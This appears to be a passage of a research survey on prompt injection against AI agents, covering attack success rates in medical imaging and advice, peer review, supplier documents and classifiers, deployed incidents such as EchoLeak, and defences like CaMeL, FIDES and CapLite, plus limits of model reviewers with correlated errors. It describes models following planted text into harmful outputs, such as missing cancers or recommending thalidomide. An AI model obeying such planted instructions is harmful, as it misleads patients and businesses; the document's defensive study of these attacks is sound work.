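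There is less evidence on the effect of reasoning, the working-out a model writes before it acts, because most models in the contest ran with it switched off. When the organisers retested Kimi K2 in both modes, the transferred attacks succeeded 30% of the time with reasoning and 35% without.

Telling a model to look for attacks may achieve little unless it has also learned how to do so. *Self-Reflection Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports an experiment with Qwen3-8B, a small open model. An instruction to look for prompt injections before acting lowered the average attack success rate only from 17.0% to 14.8%, and in banking tasks the rate rose from 31% to 37%. When a version trained to reflect on its past failures received the same instruction, attacks succeeded only 1.05% of the time.

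A model's reasoning can also help an attacker who can read it. Kurakin and colleagues used Gemini 3.8 Flash to attack Gemini 4 Argon, which resisted in every scenario when its reasoning was hidden and in 92% of scenarios when the attacker could see it.

### More attack data

Developers often train an agent on attacks that worked against it, but a larger collection of attacks does not always produce a more robust agent. He and colleagues used two automated programs, PISmith and RL-Hammer, to attack Qwen3-4B, another small open model. PISmith succeeded on 69% of the practice tasks and collected 7,132 successful attacks, while RL-Hammer succeeded on 33% and collected 4,282. The researchers trained one copy of the model on each collection by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, then tested both copies against three new kinds of attack. The most effective of the three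 hijacked the copy trained on the larger collection in 47.5% of tasks and the other copy in 27.5%.

*Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) gives the counts as 19 tasks against 11, out of 40. The researchers had picked tasks on which simple attacks already worked against the untrained model. They repeated the comparison with a second training method and a second model, making four settings in all. The larger collection gave the weaker defence in three of the four, but outside the first setting the two copies differed by only one or two tasks, too few to show a pattern. The experiment shows that the number of successful attacks in a collection is a poor measure of its value. It doesn't show that training on attacks is worse than no training, because both copies had been trained.

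He and colleagues suspect that the programs kept rewording a few tricks. Both programs earn a reward for variety, but the reward depends on differences in wording or in the predictability of the text, so they can earn it without finding a new way to deceive the agent. The researchers therefore built a program that sorts attacks by strategy and earns an extra reward for a new strategy. They trained models on its attacks, using a method designed to keep the models useful, and adaptive attacks then succeeded in at most 10% of the same 40 tasks.

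Training a model to resist hijacking can make it less useful. In the earlier comparison, training a small Llama model to imitate correct responses made it harder to hijack, but cut the share of ordinary tasks it completed from 40% to about 16%. The copy of Qwen3-4B trained on RL-Hammer's smaller collection was more robust than the other copy, but some of that advantage came with a loss of usefulness, since it completed 55% of ordinary tasks and the other copy completed 61%. With the new method, Qwen3-4B completed 65%, slightly more than before any training.

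Meta-SecAlign's history shows why a broken defence should not be treated as proof that no defence can work. Nasr and colleagues broke this model 96% of the time, and they attribute such failures to training on a fixed set of attacks. They note that image networks gained lasting robustness only when training included fresh attacks on the current version of the network, as in the adversarial training described earlier. *SecPO* (2026) applies this approach to agents and also revises Meta-SecAlign's training objective. When an adaptive attacker had 800 attempts at each AgentDojo task, it succeeded in 78.8% of tasks against Meta-SecAlign and 8.8% against the new model. A company could hardly accept an 8.8% chance of losing a large payment, but the ninefold reduction makes it unlikely that the earlier failures revealed a fixed limit.

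## Manipulated inputs in medicine, law, finance and other professional work

Researchers and contestants planted the text in those experiments to see whether agents would fail. Outside experiments, an attacker needs a reason to mislead a particular agent and a document that the agent will read. People often have both in professional work, because much of it consists of judging documents from people who want a particular answer.

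### Medical billing as a motive

Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues (2019) made this argument about American health care in *Adversarial attacks on medical machine learning*, before language models did such work. Insurers process billions of claims a year, increasingly with machine learning, and doctors and hospitals write the records used to decide those claims. Some doctors and hospitals already bill for more expensive treatments than they gave. Finlayson and colleagues call medical fraud a $250 billion industry.

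In *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems*, Finlayson, Kohane and colleagues (2018) fooled classifiers for skin cancer, collapsed lungs and diabetic eye disease. In one example, a classifier was more than 99% confident that a mole was benign, but after an invisible change to the photograph it was 100% confident that the mole was malignant. They also imagined an insurer that pays for the removal of a mole only after running a photograph through a skin-cancer classifier. A fraudster could send a picture of someone else's mole, but the insurer might notice that it shows a different patient. An invisible change to the right patient's photograph would pass that check.

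Some manipulation requires no false statement. A medical society's website advised doctors not to bill for metabolic syndrome in patients with obesity, because insurers were likely to reject that combination. It recommended billing instead for the diseases that make up the syndrome, such as high blood pressure. A doctor who followed this advice would report only true diagnoses but would choose them to influence the insurer's decision, so a ban on false claims would not prevent it.

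In 2019, Finlayson and colleagues knew of no sophisticated adversarial attack in health care. Language models have since made manipulation easier to attempt, because one sentence may change a model's answer, whereas fooling an image classifier took a calculation over thousands of pixels. *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models* lists drug companies and healthcare providers among those who could profit from such attacks.

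### Medical images and advice

*Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology* (Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues, 2025) tested four models on 18 images of confirmed cancers, from CT scans to microscope slides. The models described each image with and without planted text telling them to report a healthy organ. Some of the text was too small or faint for a person to notice easily. GPT-4o missed 22% of the cancers without the planted text and 89% with it. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the share rose from 17% to 57%. The researchers also tried two defenses: an instruction to behave ethically, and a second copy of the model to look for malicious content. The instruction reduced successful attacks on Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 64.8% to 27.8%, but neither defense protected the other three models.

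Video models have the same weakness. Zhang, Qadir and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt injection attacks on vision-language models for surgical decision support*, tested four models on 100 clips of operations and other procedures. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the most accurate, at 80%. Its accuracy fell to 71% when false text appeared briefly at the start of a clip, and to 50% when the text stayed on screen throughout. False text could make the models miss bleeding or report bleeding that wasn't there.

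The surgical attack requires breaking into the connection between the camera and the model. An intruder with that access could also mislead the surgeon directly by altering the picture. Still images are easier to tamper with, because patients and outside clinics often bring them to a hospital on a disc. Few people would gain from a missed cancer, but an applicant for life insurance might want a scan to look healthy.

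The highest attack success rate comes from *Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice* (Lee, Jun and colleagues, 2025), which simulated conversations between patients and three small commercial models. The models gave unsafe recommendations in 102 of 108 conversations with an attack and 4 of 108 without one. The researchers then attacked larger models in simulated conversations with a pregnant patient who had nausea. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each recommended thalidomide, which causes severe birth defects, in all five attempts, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in four of five.

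The test of larger models assumed that malicious code in the patient's browser altered the message before it reached the model. The same code could probably alter the model's answer too, so a more robust model would not protect this patient. The main experiment also used invented studies and guidelines to justify the most dangerous treatments. Such fake evidence is a more general worry, because an agent could also come across it in a web search.

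### Teams of medical agents

Some medical systems have several agents discuss a case before deciding, in the hope that they will correct each other. Sakib, Zhu and Uzuner (2026), in *The Model Knows Better*, tested this on 591 questions from a medical licensing exam. They inserted a passage supporting a wrong answer into the patient's record and counted how often it turned a correct answer into that wrong one. With Llama 3.3 70B, the attacks succeeded 52.2% of the time against a single model and 60.9% against a team. With the newer Qwen3.8-27B, the rates were 28.7% against a single model, and 26.8% and 21.7% against two kinds of team.

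Discussion among agents helps little because they all read the same planted passage. Most of the Llama agents in a team agreed on a wrong answer in about one record in five without an attack, and in almost two thirds of records with one. This supports the earlier point that a second signature adds little protection when both signers read the same document.

In cases where a model had followed the passage, the same model rejected it 84% to 89% of the time when asked to check it against the patient's symptoms and test results. A defence based on such checks lowered the attack's success rate to between 3.7% and 7.4%, depending on the system. Most of the original failures were therefore avoidable. But the defence relies on the recorded findings, so it offers no obvious protection against a forged test result.

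Planted medical advice may succeed because it looks like normal work. According to *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026), medical agents firmly refuse explicit requests for personal data but readily accept instructions to override an allergy warning, which look like a doctor's judgement. *Why Trust Your Agent?* (2026) warns that general benchmarks may miss outputs that endanger a patient without breaking any policy.

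Attacks succeeded far more often in these medical studies than in the public contest that Dziemian and colleagues analysed, where success rates ranged from 0.5% to 8.5%. The comparison is rough, because the medical attackers only had to change an answer. Many of the medical studies also used small or old models. They show that the weakness was widespread in 2025 and early 2026, but they don't give a success rate for the most robust models of late 2026.

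### Scientific papers

Some authors have tried to manipulate AI systems used in peer review. *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review* (2025) lists at least 13 preprints that contained hidden instructions to AI reviewers. In at least ten, the hidden text was only a demand for a positive review, and in three it specified in detail what the review should praise. The instructions can work only if a reviewer gives the paper to a language model, which many journals and conferences restrict. Some commentators have therefore justified them as self-defence, but ICLR, a leading AI conference, now treats them as research misconduct.

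It is less clear how well these instructions work. *Publish to Perish* (2025) tested instructions taken from real preprints on two papers. The model ignored the request to leave out weaknesses. It gave high ratings, but it had also given the unaltered papers average scores of about 8, so the researchers could not attribute the high ratings to the instructions. *Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Generated Reviews of Scientific Publications* (Keuper, 2025) found that simple instructions raised acceptance rates to as high as 100%, but that many models accepted more than 95% of papers even without them. An attack that raises acceptance from 96% to 100% changes only four decisions in a hundred.

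*LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (Li, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on 898 papers containing an instruction invisible to human readers. It measured the effect only on papers that a model had rated below 8 out of 10 without the instruction. The instruction raised a substantial share of these papers to 8 or more, although the effect varied sharply between model families.

Even without an attack, the reviewer's choice of model may also raise or lower an author's scores considerably. Llama 3.3 70B rated papers from one conference an average of 2.43 points higher than human reviewers did, while GPT-5.4 rated papers from another conference about half a point lower.

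### Engineering, purchasing and customs

Companies also use language models to turn suppliers' documents into structured records, such as hazard labels and customs codes. *When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026) reports 3,000 attempts to manipulate this work, of which 1,953 (65.1%) succeeded. The average success rate was 59.0% for customs classification, 62.8% for purchasing and 70.4% for quality inspection. The attacker's aim mattered more than the task. Attempts to falsify the record were the most successful in every task, with success rates from 74% in purchasing to 97% in predicting when machines need maintenance.

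For a dishonest supplier, hidden text has an advantage over printing a false figure on the specification sheet, because anyone who later opens the sheet sees the correct figure. The false entry then looks like the agent's mistake, and the buyer may find it hard to prove that the supplier intended it.

### Law, hiring, finance and software

None of these experiments tests an agent on legal contracts, job applications, company accounts or program code. Their success rates therefore can't be applied to AI lawyers, recruiters, auditors or software engineers. The general agent benchmarks include banking and office tasks, but moving money is quite different from judging whether a company's accounts are honest.

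It is easy to find people with a motive to manipulate the inputs to AI agents in these professions. A company being sued may have to give the other side thousands of documents, and would benefit if the opposing lawyers' agent overlooked the damaging ones. The lawyers might never notice the omission, whereas a missing payment eventually shows up in the accounts. Job applicants write their own CVs, companies that want loans prepare their own accounts, and software engineers routinely use code from strangers.

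Hiring looks most like peer review, because applicants, like authors, submit a document in the hope of a high rating. Applicants are therefore likely to try the same manipulation, but how often it would work depends on the model, its instructions and what else the recruiter checks.

### Decisions based on the attacker's text

In many of these cases, the attacker writes part of the material that a model judges. *JevAdvBench* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied this situation with Jev, a model that chooses from a fixed set of answers and attaches a probability or confidence to its choice. Companies can use such models to sort support requests or approve claims automatically.

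The researchers used 862 questions and twelve kinds of attack. They attacked only questions that Jev had answered correctly, and used language models to filter out changes that altered the correct answer. The attacks turned 46.3% of the correct decisions into wrong ones. When they resent the original requests, only 0.17% of the answers were wrong. The table shows eight of the attacks.

| Change to the request | Correct decisions that became wrong |
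|---|---|
| Different order of answer options | 2.4% |
| Rephrased sentence | 8.0% |
| Synonyms | 9.1% |
| Altered characters within words | 24.1% |
| Third party's opinion | 57.5% |
| Irrelevant background | 67.4% |
| Flawed argument for a wrong answer | 77.2% |
| Command to give a wrong answer | 92.0% |

The changes most like classical adversarial examples, which leave the content almost the same, had the least effect. Changing the order of the evidence was an exception, with a rate of 72.0%, but this was tested on only 25 questions. Adding new text had a much larger effect, even when the text contained no command. In one example, a bad argument led Jev to classify a question about the daily limit on virtual cards as one about the account balance. This is further evidence that theorems about nearby inputs do not cover the main danger for systems that read text.

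The attackers could query Jev repeatedly and see its probabilities, which helped them considerably. In a sample of cases, the first attempt succeeded 13.1% of the time and the full search 43.2%. For most questions, the reference answer was Jev's own stable answer rather than a person's, although other models agreed with nearly all of these answers. Without further adjustment, the same attacks also changed 34.0% to 51.7% of correct decisions by eight open models.

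Hu and colleagues also simulated a service that acts on a decision only if the model's confidence is at least 0.8 and sends the rest to a person. Among answers that had been correct and confident, 58.7% still met the threshold under attack, and 23.5% of those were now wrong. The service would act wrongly on 0.587 × 0.235, or 13.8%, of these requests. The 41.3% that fell below the threshold would go to human reviewers, so an attacker could also use this method to overload them.

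### Incidents in deployed agents

Security researchers have found such flaws in agents already in use. In June 2025, Aim Security disclosed EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can read a company's email and files. An outsider could have extracted internal data by sending a single email, without any employee clicking on anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw and said no customers had been affected.

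In July 2026, *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) reported that four research teams had broken the security of AI agents in about ten days. One team, at Manifold Security, found that other browser extensions could make Anthropic's Claude for Chrome read a user's email, documents and calendar. Claude's extension did not check whether a click came from the user or from another program. This is an ordinary software flaw, and it would have existed even if the model ignored every planted instruction.

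Neither demonstration is evidence that a criminal harmed a client. *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reported in August that criminals were developing tools to attack agents, which shows intent but not success. Researchers who hid instructions in preprints went further, because they tried to influence real decisions. But finding an instruction in a paper doesn't show whether a reviewer used a model or whether the instruction changed the outcome. No client is known to have lost money in any of these cases, and no patient is known to have been harmed.

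The lack of known victims is only weak evidence that there are none. If an agent enters a false value from a specification sheet, its employer will probably treat this as an ordinary mistake. A company that discovers an attack may keep quiet to protect its reputation. Security firms have a commercial reason to publicise the flaws they find, so demonstrations are probably overrepresented in the news.

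### Counts of malicious text

Counts of planted text have similar problems. Outsiders can search public preprints but not a company's invoices or a hospital's records, so the 13 preprints may reflect where people can look more than which professions attract the most attacks. Several also shared identical or nearly identical wording, which makes them easy to find. A search for known phrases would miss a well-written argument of the kind that worked against Jev.

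Automatic scanning can also make the number too high. Suppose that 100 out of a million documents contain planted instructions, and a scanner finds 80 of them but wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless documents. It will report about 1,080 documents, only 80 of which contain an attack. Researchers' test pages and articles that quote known attacks would be likely false alarms. Even a perfect count would measure only attempts. Estimating harm would also require knowing how many agents read each document, how many followed its instructions and what they were able to do.

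### Mistakes without an attacker

An agent can also fail a client when nobody is trying to mislead it. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that are easy for people, such as counting the mugs in a picture. The questions come in groups of four similar ones. The researchers measured how often a model answered correctly on a single try, and how often it would be right on all 16 tries if it answered each of the four questions in a group four times. The top five models scored 96% to 98% on the first measure but averaged 85.8% on the second. The table shows four of the 18 models.

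| Model | Correct on a single try | Correct on all 16 tries |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% |

If each try by GPT-6.2 Astra had an independent 97.8% chance of being correct, it would get all 16 right about 70% of the time (0.978¹⁶). It did much better because its mistakes were concentrated in a few questions that it nearly always got wrong. Counting a question as solved if any of four tries was correct raised its score only from 97.8% to 97.9%. Across all the models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model never got right and half from questions it sometimes got right.

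A company can catch many of the mistakes that vary between runs by running a task twice and comparing the answers. This does not catch a mistake that a model makes every time, and checking with a different model may not catch it either. On one question about spatial relations, 15 of the 18 models failed.

About 73% of the wrong answers came from errors in visual perception, which matters for agents that read scans or technical drawings. In another 8%, the model missed a changed detail and answered a familiar version of the question. An agent might make the same mistake with a contract that departs from the standard form in one clause.

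The researchers chose questions that some models had failed, so the error rates are probably higher than on ordinary easy questions. Individual people got 90.8% of the original questions right, even though the researchers had kept only those that at least three out of four people could answer. The researchers didn't measure whether the same person would be right 16 times in a row, so the study doesn't show that people are more consistent than the best models.

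Jev's results show that consistency without an attacker is also a poor guide to robustness. A company therefore has to test for both ordinary mistakes and manipulation, and which costs more depends on the work. Suppose an agent makes a mistake on 2% of 10,000 payment requests, and one forged request costs the company €50,000. The 200 ordinary mistakes cost more in total if they average more than €250 each. Many cost less, because an honest supplier will usually return an overpayment.

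## Software limits around the model

A company that can't prevent every manipulation of its agent can still limit what a manipulated agent can do. Suppose the invoice agent can only request payments, and a short program carries out a request if the account number is on a list of approved suppliers. The program compares numbers and doesn't interpret the invoice, so nothing written in the invoice can change the result. A programmer can read the code and confirm that it works for every possible request.

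Nobody can check a learned model in this way, even one trained as a defence. In *CommandSans*, Das, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues (2025) trained a small model to delete any text addressed to an AI system from the documents an agent reads. On AgentDojo, this cut the success rate of a standard attack on GPT-4o from 34.67% to 3.48% without making the agent less useful. That is a good result for a defence that needs little compute, but some attacks still succeeded, and an attacker who adapted to the defence might do better.

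### CaMeL

CaMeL, a 2025 design from Google DeepMind, uses ordinary software to control every action. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, gives the example of a user who asks an assistant to find Bob's address in the latest email and send him a reminder about a meeting.

1. A planning model reads the user's request and nothing else. It writes a short program: fetch the latest email, find Bob's address in it, send the reminder to that address.
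2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program line by line. When a step requires understanding the email, the interpreter hands it to a second, quarantined model. This model has no tools and must answer in a fixed format, here an email address.
3. The interpreter tags every value with its origin. Bob's address came from an email, so it counts as untrusted.
4. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks a rule. It always permits reading email, but it sends a message only if the recipient is trusted. Otherwise it asks the user.

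An instruction hidden in the email can't add a step to the program, because the planning model finished writing the program before the system opened the email. The instruction could still make the quarantined model return the attacker's address as Bob's. The two-model design Willison proposed in 2023 had no protection against this, and CaMeL adds that protection with its tags and rules.

*Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025) lists several gaps in CaMeL's protection. CaMeL trusts the user's request, so a fraudster can get past it by persuading an employee to paste in a malicious request. It doesn't inspect the agent's final answer, so a planted instruction can reappear in a summary and mislead the reader. Someone also has to write and maintain a rule for every tool, and in a company with hundreds of tools the rules may become inconsistent.

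### Information-flow control

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a Microsoft system that lets an agent plan as it goes. FIDES labels all data with whether it is trusted and who may read it. When the agent combines pieces of data, the result gets the strictest combination of their labels. If Ann, Ben and Carla may read a purchase order, and Ben, Carla and Dev may read an invoice, only Ben and Carla may receive a summary of both.

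Software then enforces two rules. The agent may take a consequential action, such as a payment, only if no untrusted data influenced the decision. It may send data only to people allowed to read it.

The first rule would cripple an ordinary agent, because everything the agent does after reading a single invoice becomes untrusted. FIDES therefore stores untrusted text in variables, which the planning model can pass to tools without reading them. If the plan depends on what a document contains, the planning model can have a quarantined model answer a yes-or-no question about it. An attacker may be able to make that answer wrong, but can't use a yes or no to give the planning model instructions.

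On AgentDojo, 152 attacks succeeded against an unprotected agent running on GPT-4o. With FIDES and its rules in place, three attacks counted as successes under AgentDojo's scoring, but Costa and colleagues judged that none of the three broke those rules. The table shows how many tasks the agents completed when nobody attacked them. The last column gives the share of tasks in which the right sequence of actions depends on what the agent reads.

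| Type of task | Unprotected | Rules alone | FIDES with rules | Steps depend on what the agent reads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% | 5.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% | 10.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% | 43.8% |
| Workplace chat | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% | 42.9% |

Some of this loss is deliberate. Many banking tasks require the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which the first rule forbids. Other tasks failed because GPT-4o confused variable names or made unnecessary tool calls. With o1, a stronger OpenAI model, the share of travel tasks completed rose from 41% to 68%. Both models are old, so such errors probably cause fewer failures today, but a better model still can't complete the tasks that the rules forbid.

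The comparison also makes the unprotected agent look more useful than it is in practice. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) point out in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* that companies often make such agents ask a person before every consequential action. In their tests, an agent with no labels completed 24.3% of AgentDojo tasks without asking anyone. An improved version of FIDES, whose planning model knows the rules and tries to avoid breaking them, completed 59.1%. At equal completion rates, the labels reduced the number of approvals by a factor of 1.5 to 2.6.

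The guarantee covers data that the agent passes on directly, but an outsider who sees which tools the agent calls may still infer something about the data that led to those calls. The guarantee also depends on correct labels. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (May 2026) announced FIDES as an experimental feature of the company's toolkit for building agents. In that version, data from any tool the programmer forgets to label counts as trusted and public, so one omission can let untrusted text through.

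### Withdrawing tools

A simpler method is to take dangerous tools away from the agent when it first reads untrusted content. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, from November 2026, proves what this achieves, with proofs verified by the proof checker Isabelle. The paper compares an agent with an imaginary twin that has the same plan and the same software controls but never obeys untrusted text. The agent counts as secure if it can leak only those differences in the user's data that the twin would also reveal in response to some message from the attacker. An assistant whose job is to send the user's calendar to anyone who requests a meeting can therefore be secure, but not if a planted instruction can make it add a password-reset code.

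The main theorem is that the agent is secure in this sense if the first untrusted read removes every tool a planted instruction could call, and nothing restores those tools. This holds for every plan and every text an attacker might write. The theorem assumes that each planted instruction triggers a single tool call, and that when the model follows one doesn't depend on secrets or on which calls the software has blocked.

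Verdicts on 25 small example agents show how easily a sensible-looking design fails. If the plan is to read an email, then read a secret, and only then withdraw the sending tool, a planted instruction can make the agent send the secret before the tool is withdrawn. A limit of one message per task fails if a planted instruction makes the agent use up that message before it sends the real reply. One example with tags like CaMeL's is secure against every attack, but only because it also blocks the honest reply.

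The paper's list of exclusions matters more for the invoice agent than the theorem does. The proofs cover only leaks of information, and a fraudulent payment need not leak anything. Withdrawing the payment tool would prevent such a payment, but it would also stop the agent from paying real invoices after reading them. The proofs also exclude planner errors, agents whose model chooses each step as it goes, and tools run by the attacker, such as a web search, whose replies can depend on the query. They rest on seven assumptions about the deployment, including that every tool call passes through the controlling software and that outsiders cannot write to any source that counts as trusted. A trusted calendar that accepts invitations from strangers breaks the assumption about outsiders.

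### Small models and CapLite

CaMeL works only if the planning model can write a program that runs. In *CapLite*, Xu, Liu and Nakayama (2026) tested this on AgentDojo with 15 open-weight models, most small enough to run on a company's own computers. CaMeL let through only 20 of 13,935 attacks, but with eight of the models, more than 15% of its programs failed to run. With IBM's Granite-4.2-8B, 68% failed.

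Defences that have the model write the permissions failed in the opposite way. With a system called Progent, attacks succeeded on 14 of the 15 models because the software enforced permissions that were too broad. A guarantee enforced by code is only as good as the code's rules, so it matters who writes them.

CapLite derives the rules from the tool descriptions and the user's request, so the model doesn't control them. The model must commit to a list of actions before it reads any document, and it can't add to the list later. The software then permits a payment or message only if the user's request states the recipient, the amount and anything else that determines whom or what the action affects. If the request leaves one of these out, CapLite asks the user.

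None of the 13,935 attacks succeeded. This means more than the zero successes reported for Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios, because it follows from how the software works, even if an attack misleads the model. When Xu and colleagues removed the check on recipients and amounts, 106 of 7,432 attacks succeeded. When they instead let the model add actions after reading, 53 did.

Under attack, CapLite completed far fewer tasks than an unprotected agent (29.0% compared with 50.2%) and slightly more than CaMeL (27.2%). It used 17,100 tokens per task, compared with CaMeL's 93,700. With CapLite, planted text can still influence dates, the wording of messages and the agent's final answer.

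### Checking the output

Software can also inspect what a model produces. Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, put three secrets into a model's instructions and let an adaptive attacker try to extract them. In April, they reported results for nine configurations:

- With no defence, the model revealed everything almost immediately.
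- Five single defences, such as warnings in the instructions or screening of incoming messages, all collapsed within 300 rounds of ten attacks.
- All the defences together, except for an output check, leaked harmless fragments in 23 of 5,000 attacks.
- The two configurations with an output check in ordinary code leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks.

The last result is weaker than it looks because the output check blocked any response that contained text from the instructions, and the researchers detected leaks by searching for the same kind of text. A response that spelled a secret backwards would have passed the check and not been counted as a leak. Several of the researchers also work for Swept AI, which sells tools for verifying such defences.

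Exact matching works much better for payments than for secrets. It can miss a secret that is spelled backwards, which a thief can still use. A bank sends money to the account number exactly as it appears in the payment order, so a program that compares that number with a list checks exactly what determines where the money goes.

### The invoice agent redesigned

The company can rebuild its invoice agent from these parts. The plan is the same every week, so a programmer can write it once, and the agent doesn't need a model to generate it.

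1. The program fetches the new invoices.
2. A quarantined model without tools reads each invoice and returns three values: the supplier's name, the order number and the amount.
3. The program looks up the purchase order and the supplier's bank account in the company's own records. It ignores any account number on the invoice.
4. It pays if the order belongs to that supplier and enough of the order is still unpaid to cover the amount. It sends every other invoice to a clerk.

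Even if a fraudster's planted text takes complete control of the quarantined model, the model can return only three values, and the program will pay only approved suppliers, never more than the company has ordered from them. The company can work out its largest possible loss in advance by adding up its open orders, and any money paid in error goes to a business it knows. These limits hold only if nothing the agent reads can alter the supplier list. If an email could change a bank account in the list, forged requests would work again, so the company must call the supplier to confirm each change.

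The amount is harder to protect. Suppose the company has ordered goods for €10,000 and received €6,000 worth so far. An invoice for the full €10,000 passes every check, whether the supplier lied or the model was misled by planted text, and the company overpays by €4,000. If warehouse staff record what arrives, the program can compare the invoice with their record and pay only €6,000. But if the only evidence of delivery is the supplier's own delivery note, or if a consultant bills for hours that nobody else recorded, the program has nothing reliable to compare the amount with.

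The amount on an invoice comes from an untrusted document, so strict versions of the earlier designs, which require every detail of a payment to be trusted, would block every invoice payment. CapLite would ask the user to confirm each amount. The company has to decide to accept untrusted amounts up to a trusted limit. It can't derive that decision from a proof, because the decision depends on how much the company is willing to lose.

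The agent's weekly summary for the finance director has the same weakness. Costa and colleagues note that an email can still instruct a quarantined model to produce an empty summary, even when every action is safe. The program can take the totals from the company's payment records, but a sentence such as "the supplier explained the delay" is only as reliable as its source document and the model that read it.

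### What each design gives up

Each of these designs either falls outside the conditions of an impossibility theorem or makes the failure harmless, so none refutes a theorem, and each gives something up in return.

| Design | Theorem | Why it does not prevent safe operation | What the company gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL and FIDES | Pant and colleagues, on instructions and data in one representation | Software outside the model keeps untrusted text from deciding on consequential actions | Actions that depend freely on what a document contains |
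| Withdrawn tools | Wolf and colleagues, on prompts that bring out bad behaviour | The misbehaving model has no harmful tool left to call | Using those tools after reading untrusted content |
| Blocking instead of rewriting | Bhatt and colleagues, on input rewriters | The theorem excludes systems that may refuse | Some legitimate requests and answers |
| Approved supplier list | Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, on claims an agent can't check | The account number comes from a source the attacker can't change | Paying a new account without a separate check |
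| CapLite | Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian | The user must state or confirm the recipient and amount of every payment, so a forged document can't redirect money on its own | Paying without asking when the user did not state the recipient or amount |

The theorems about nearby errors also matter less. Almost every invoice may be close to one that the quarantined model misreads, but a misreading can no longer cause a payment to a stranger.

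### Which professional tasks fit

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Willison, 2025) discusses a paper by researchers from IBM, Google, Microsoft and elsewhere. The paper's designs deliberately prevent agents from solving arbitrary tasks. How much a company loses from this restriction depends on how varied the work is.

Restrictions barely hinder an agent when the same steps work whatever the documents contain. Kolluri and colleagues tested agents that had to comment on or upvote posts on websites where attackers had planted instructions. Between 14.6% and 61.1% of the attacks diverted the unprotected agents, depending on the model and the website. The restricted agent never saw the planted text, so none of the attacks diverted it. It needed no approvals and completed at least as many tasks as the unprotected agents. Professional tasks with similarly fixed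 steps include paying invoices against orders, filing court documents by case number, sending appointment reminders and copying figures from forms into a ledger.

Software limits suit tasks with a few possible outcomes fairly well. An agent that sorts insurance claims can choose between "pay", "reject" and "send to a specialist", and software can limit what each choice triggers. Planted text can still push a claim into the wrong category, so the company has to cap the amount that "pay" can release.

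Software limits are poorly suited to open-ended investigation. A lawyer reads one document to find out which to request next, a doctor orders a test because of an earlier result, and an engineer tracing a fault chooses each check based on what the last one showed. These steps can't be planned in advance, and rules that stop untrusted documents from influencing actions would block most of the work. A company can still restrict such an agent to reading and reporting. The agent then can't send confidential files to an outsider, but it can overlook the decisive document or recommend the wrong drug, and checks on its tool calls won't detect these errors.

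Rules about the origin of data also don't ensure good judgement. In one of the FIDES tests, the user asked the agent to change a bank password if any recent transaction looked suspicious. The agent saw a large amount, which counted as trusted data, and changed the password without reading the transaction's untrusted description. It broke no rule, but the description might have explained the payment.

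## Human oversight and the decision to deploy

Companies rely on reviewers, either people or other models, to catch the mistakes that software limits miss. If some of an agent's failures are unavoidable, the reviewer has to be right on the inputs where the agent is wrong. Spot checks don't achieve this against an attacker, because a clerk who re-reads a random 5% of invoices will miss a single manipulated one 95% of the time. Reviewing everything helps only to the extent that the reviewer's mistakes differ from the agent's.

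### When two models make the same mistake

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, studied pairs of models that judge the same claims. Let p₁ and p₂ be the shares of false claims that each model accepts, and let ρ be the correlation between their mistakes, which is 0 if the mistakes are unrelated. The share of false claims that both models accept is then

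p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

Suppose an agent accepts 10% of false claims and its reviewer accepts 5%. If their mistakes are unrelated, 0.5% of false claims get past both. If the reviewer accepts only false claims that the agent also accepts, 5% get past both, and the review catches half of the agent's mistakes. Gorbett and colleagues measured an average correlation of about 0.25 between models' written answers. If the agent's and reviewer's mistakes had a correlation of 0.25, 2.1% of false claims would get past both, about four times the share for unrelated mistakes.

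Using a reviewer from a different developer helped surprisingly little. Among 15 open-weight models, pairing different model families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 when the researchers read the models' judgements from their internal activity. The share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and this share rose slightly when the researchers read the activity another way. A more accurate reviewer may therefore help more than a less similar one.

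Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, found similar overlap in multiple-choice tests of 71 models. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random guesses. More accurate models agreed even more often. Some of this agreement may come from mistakes in the answer key, since accurate models that agree on the right answer would then be counted as wrong.

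A reviewer with the same evidence as the agent also has little to compare the work with. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) points out that a model reviewing another model's code without a specification can check the code only against itself, not against what the customer wanted. The correlations above come from ordinary questions, and an attacker can make matters worse by looking for a document that misleads both models.

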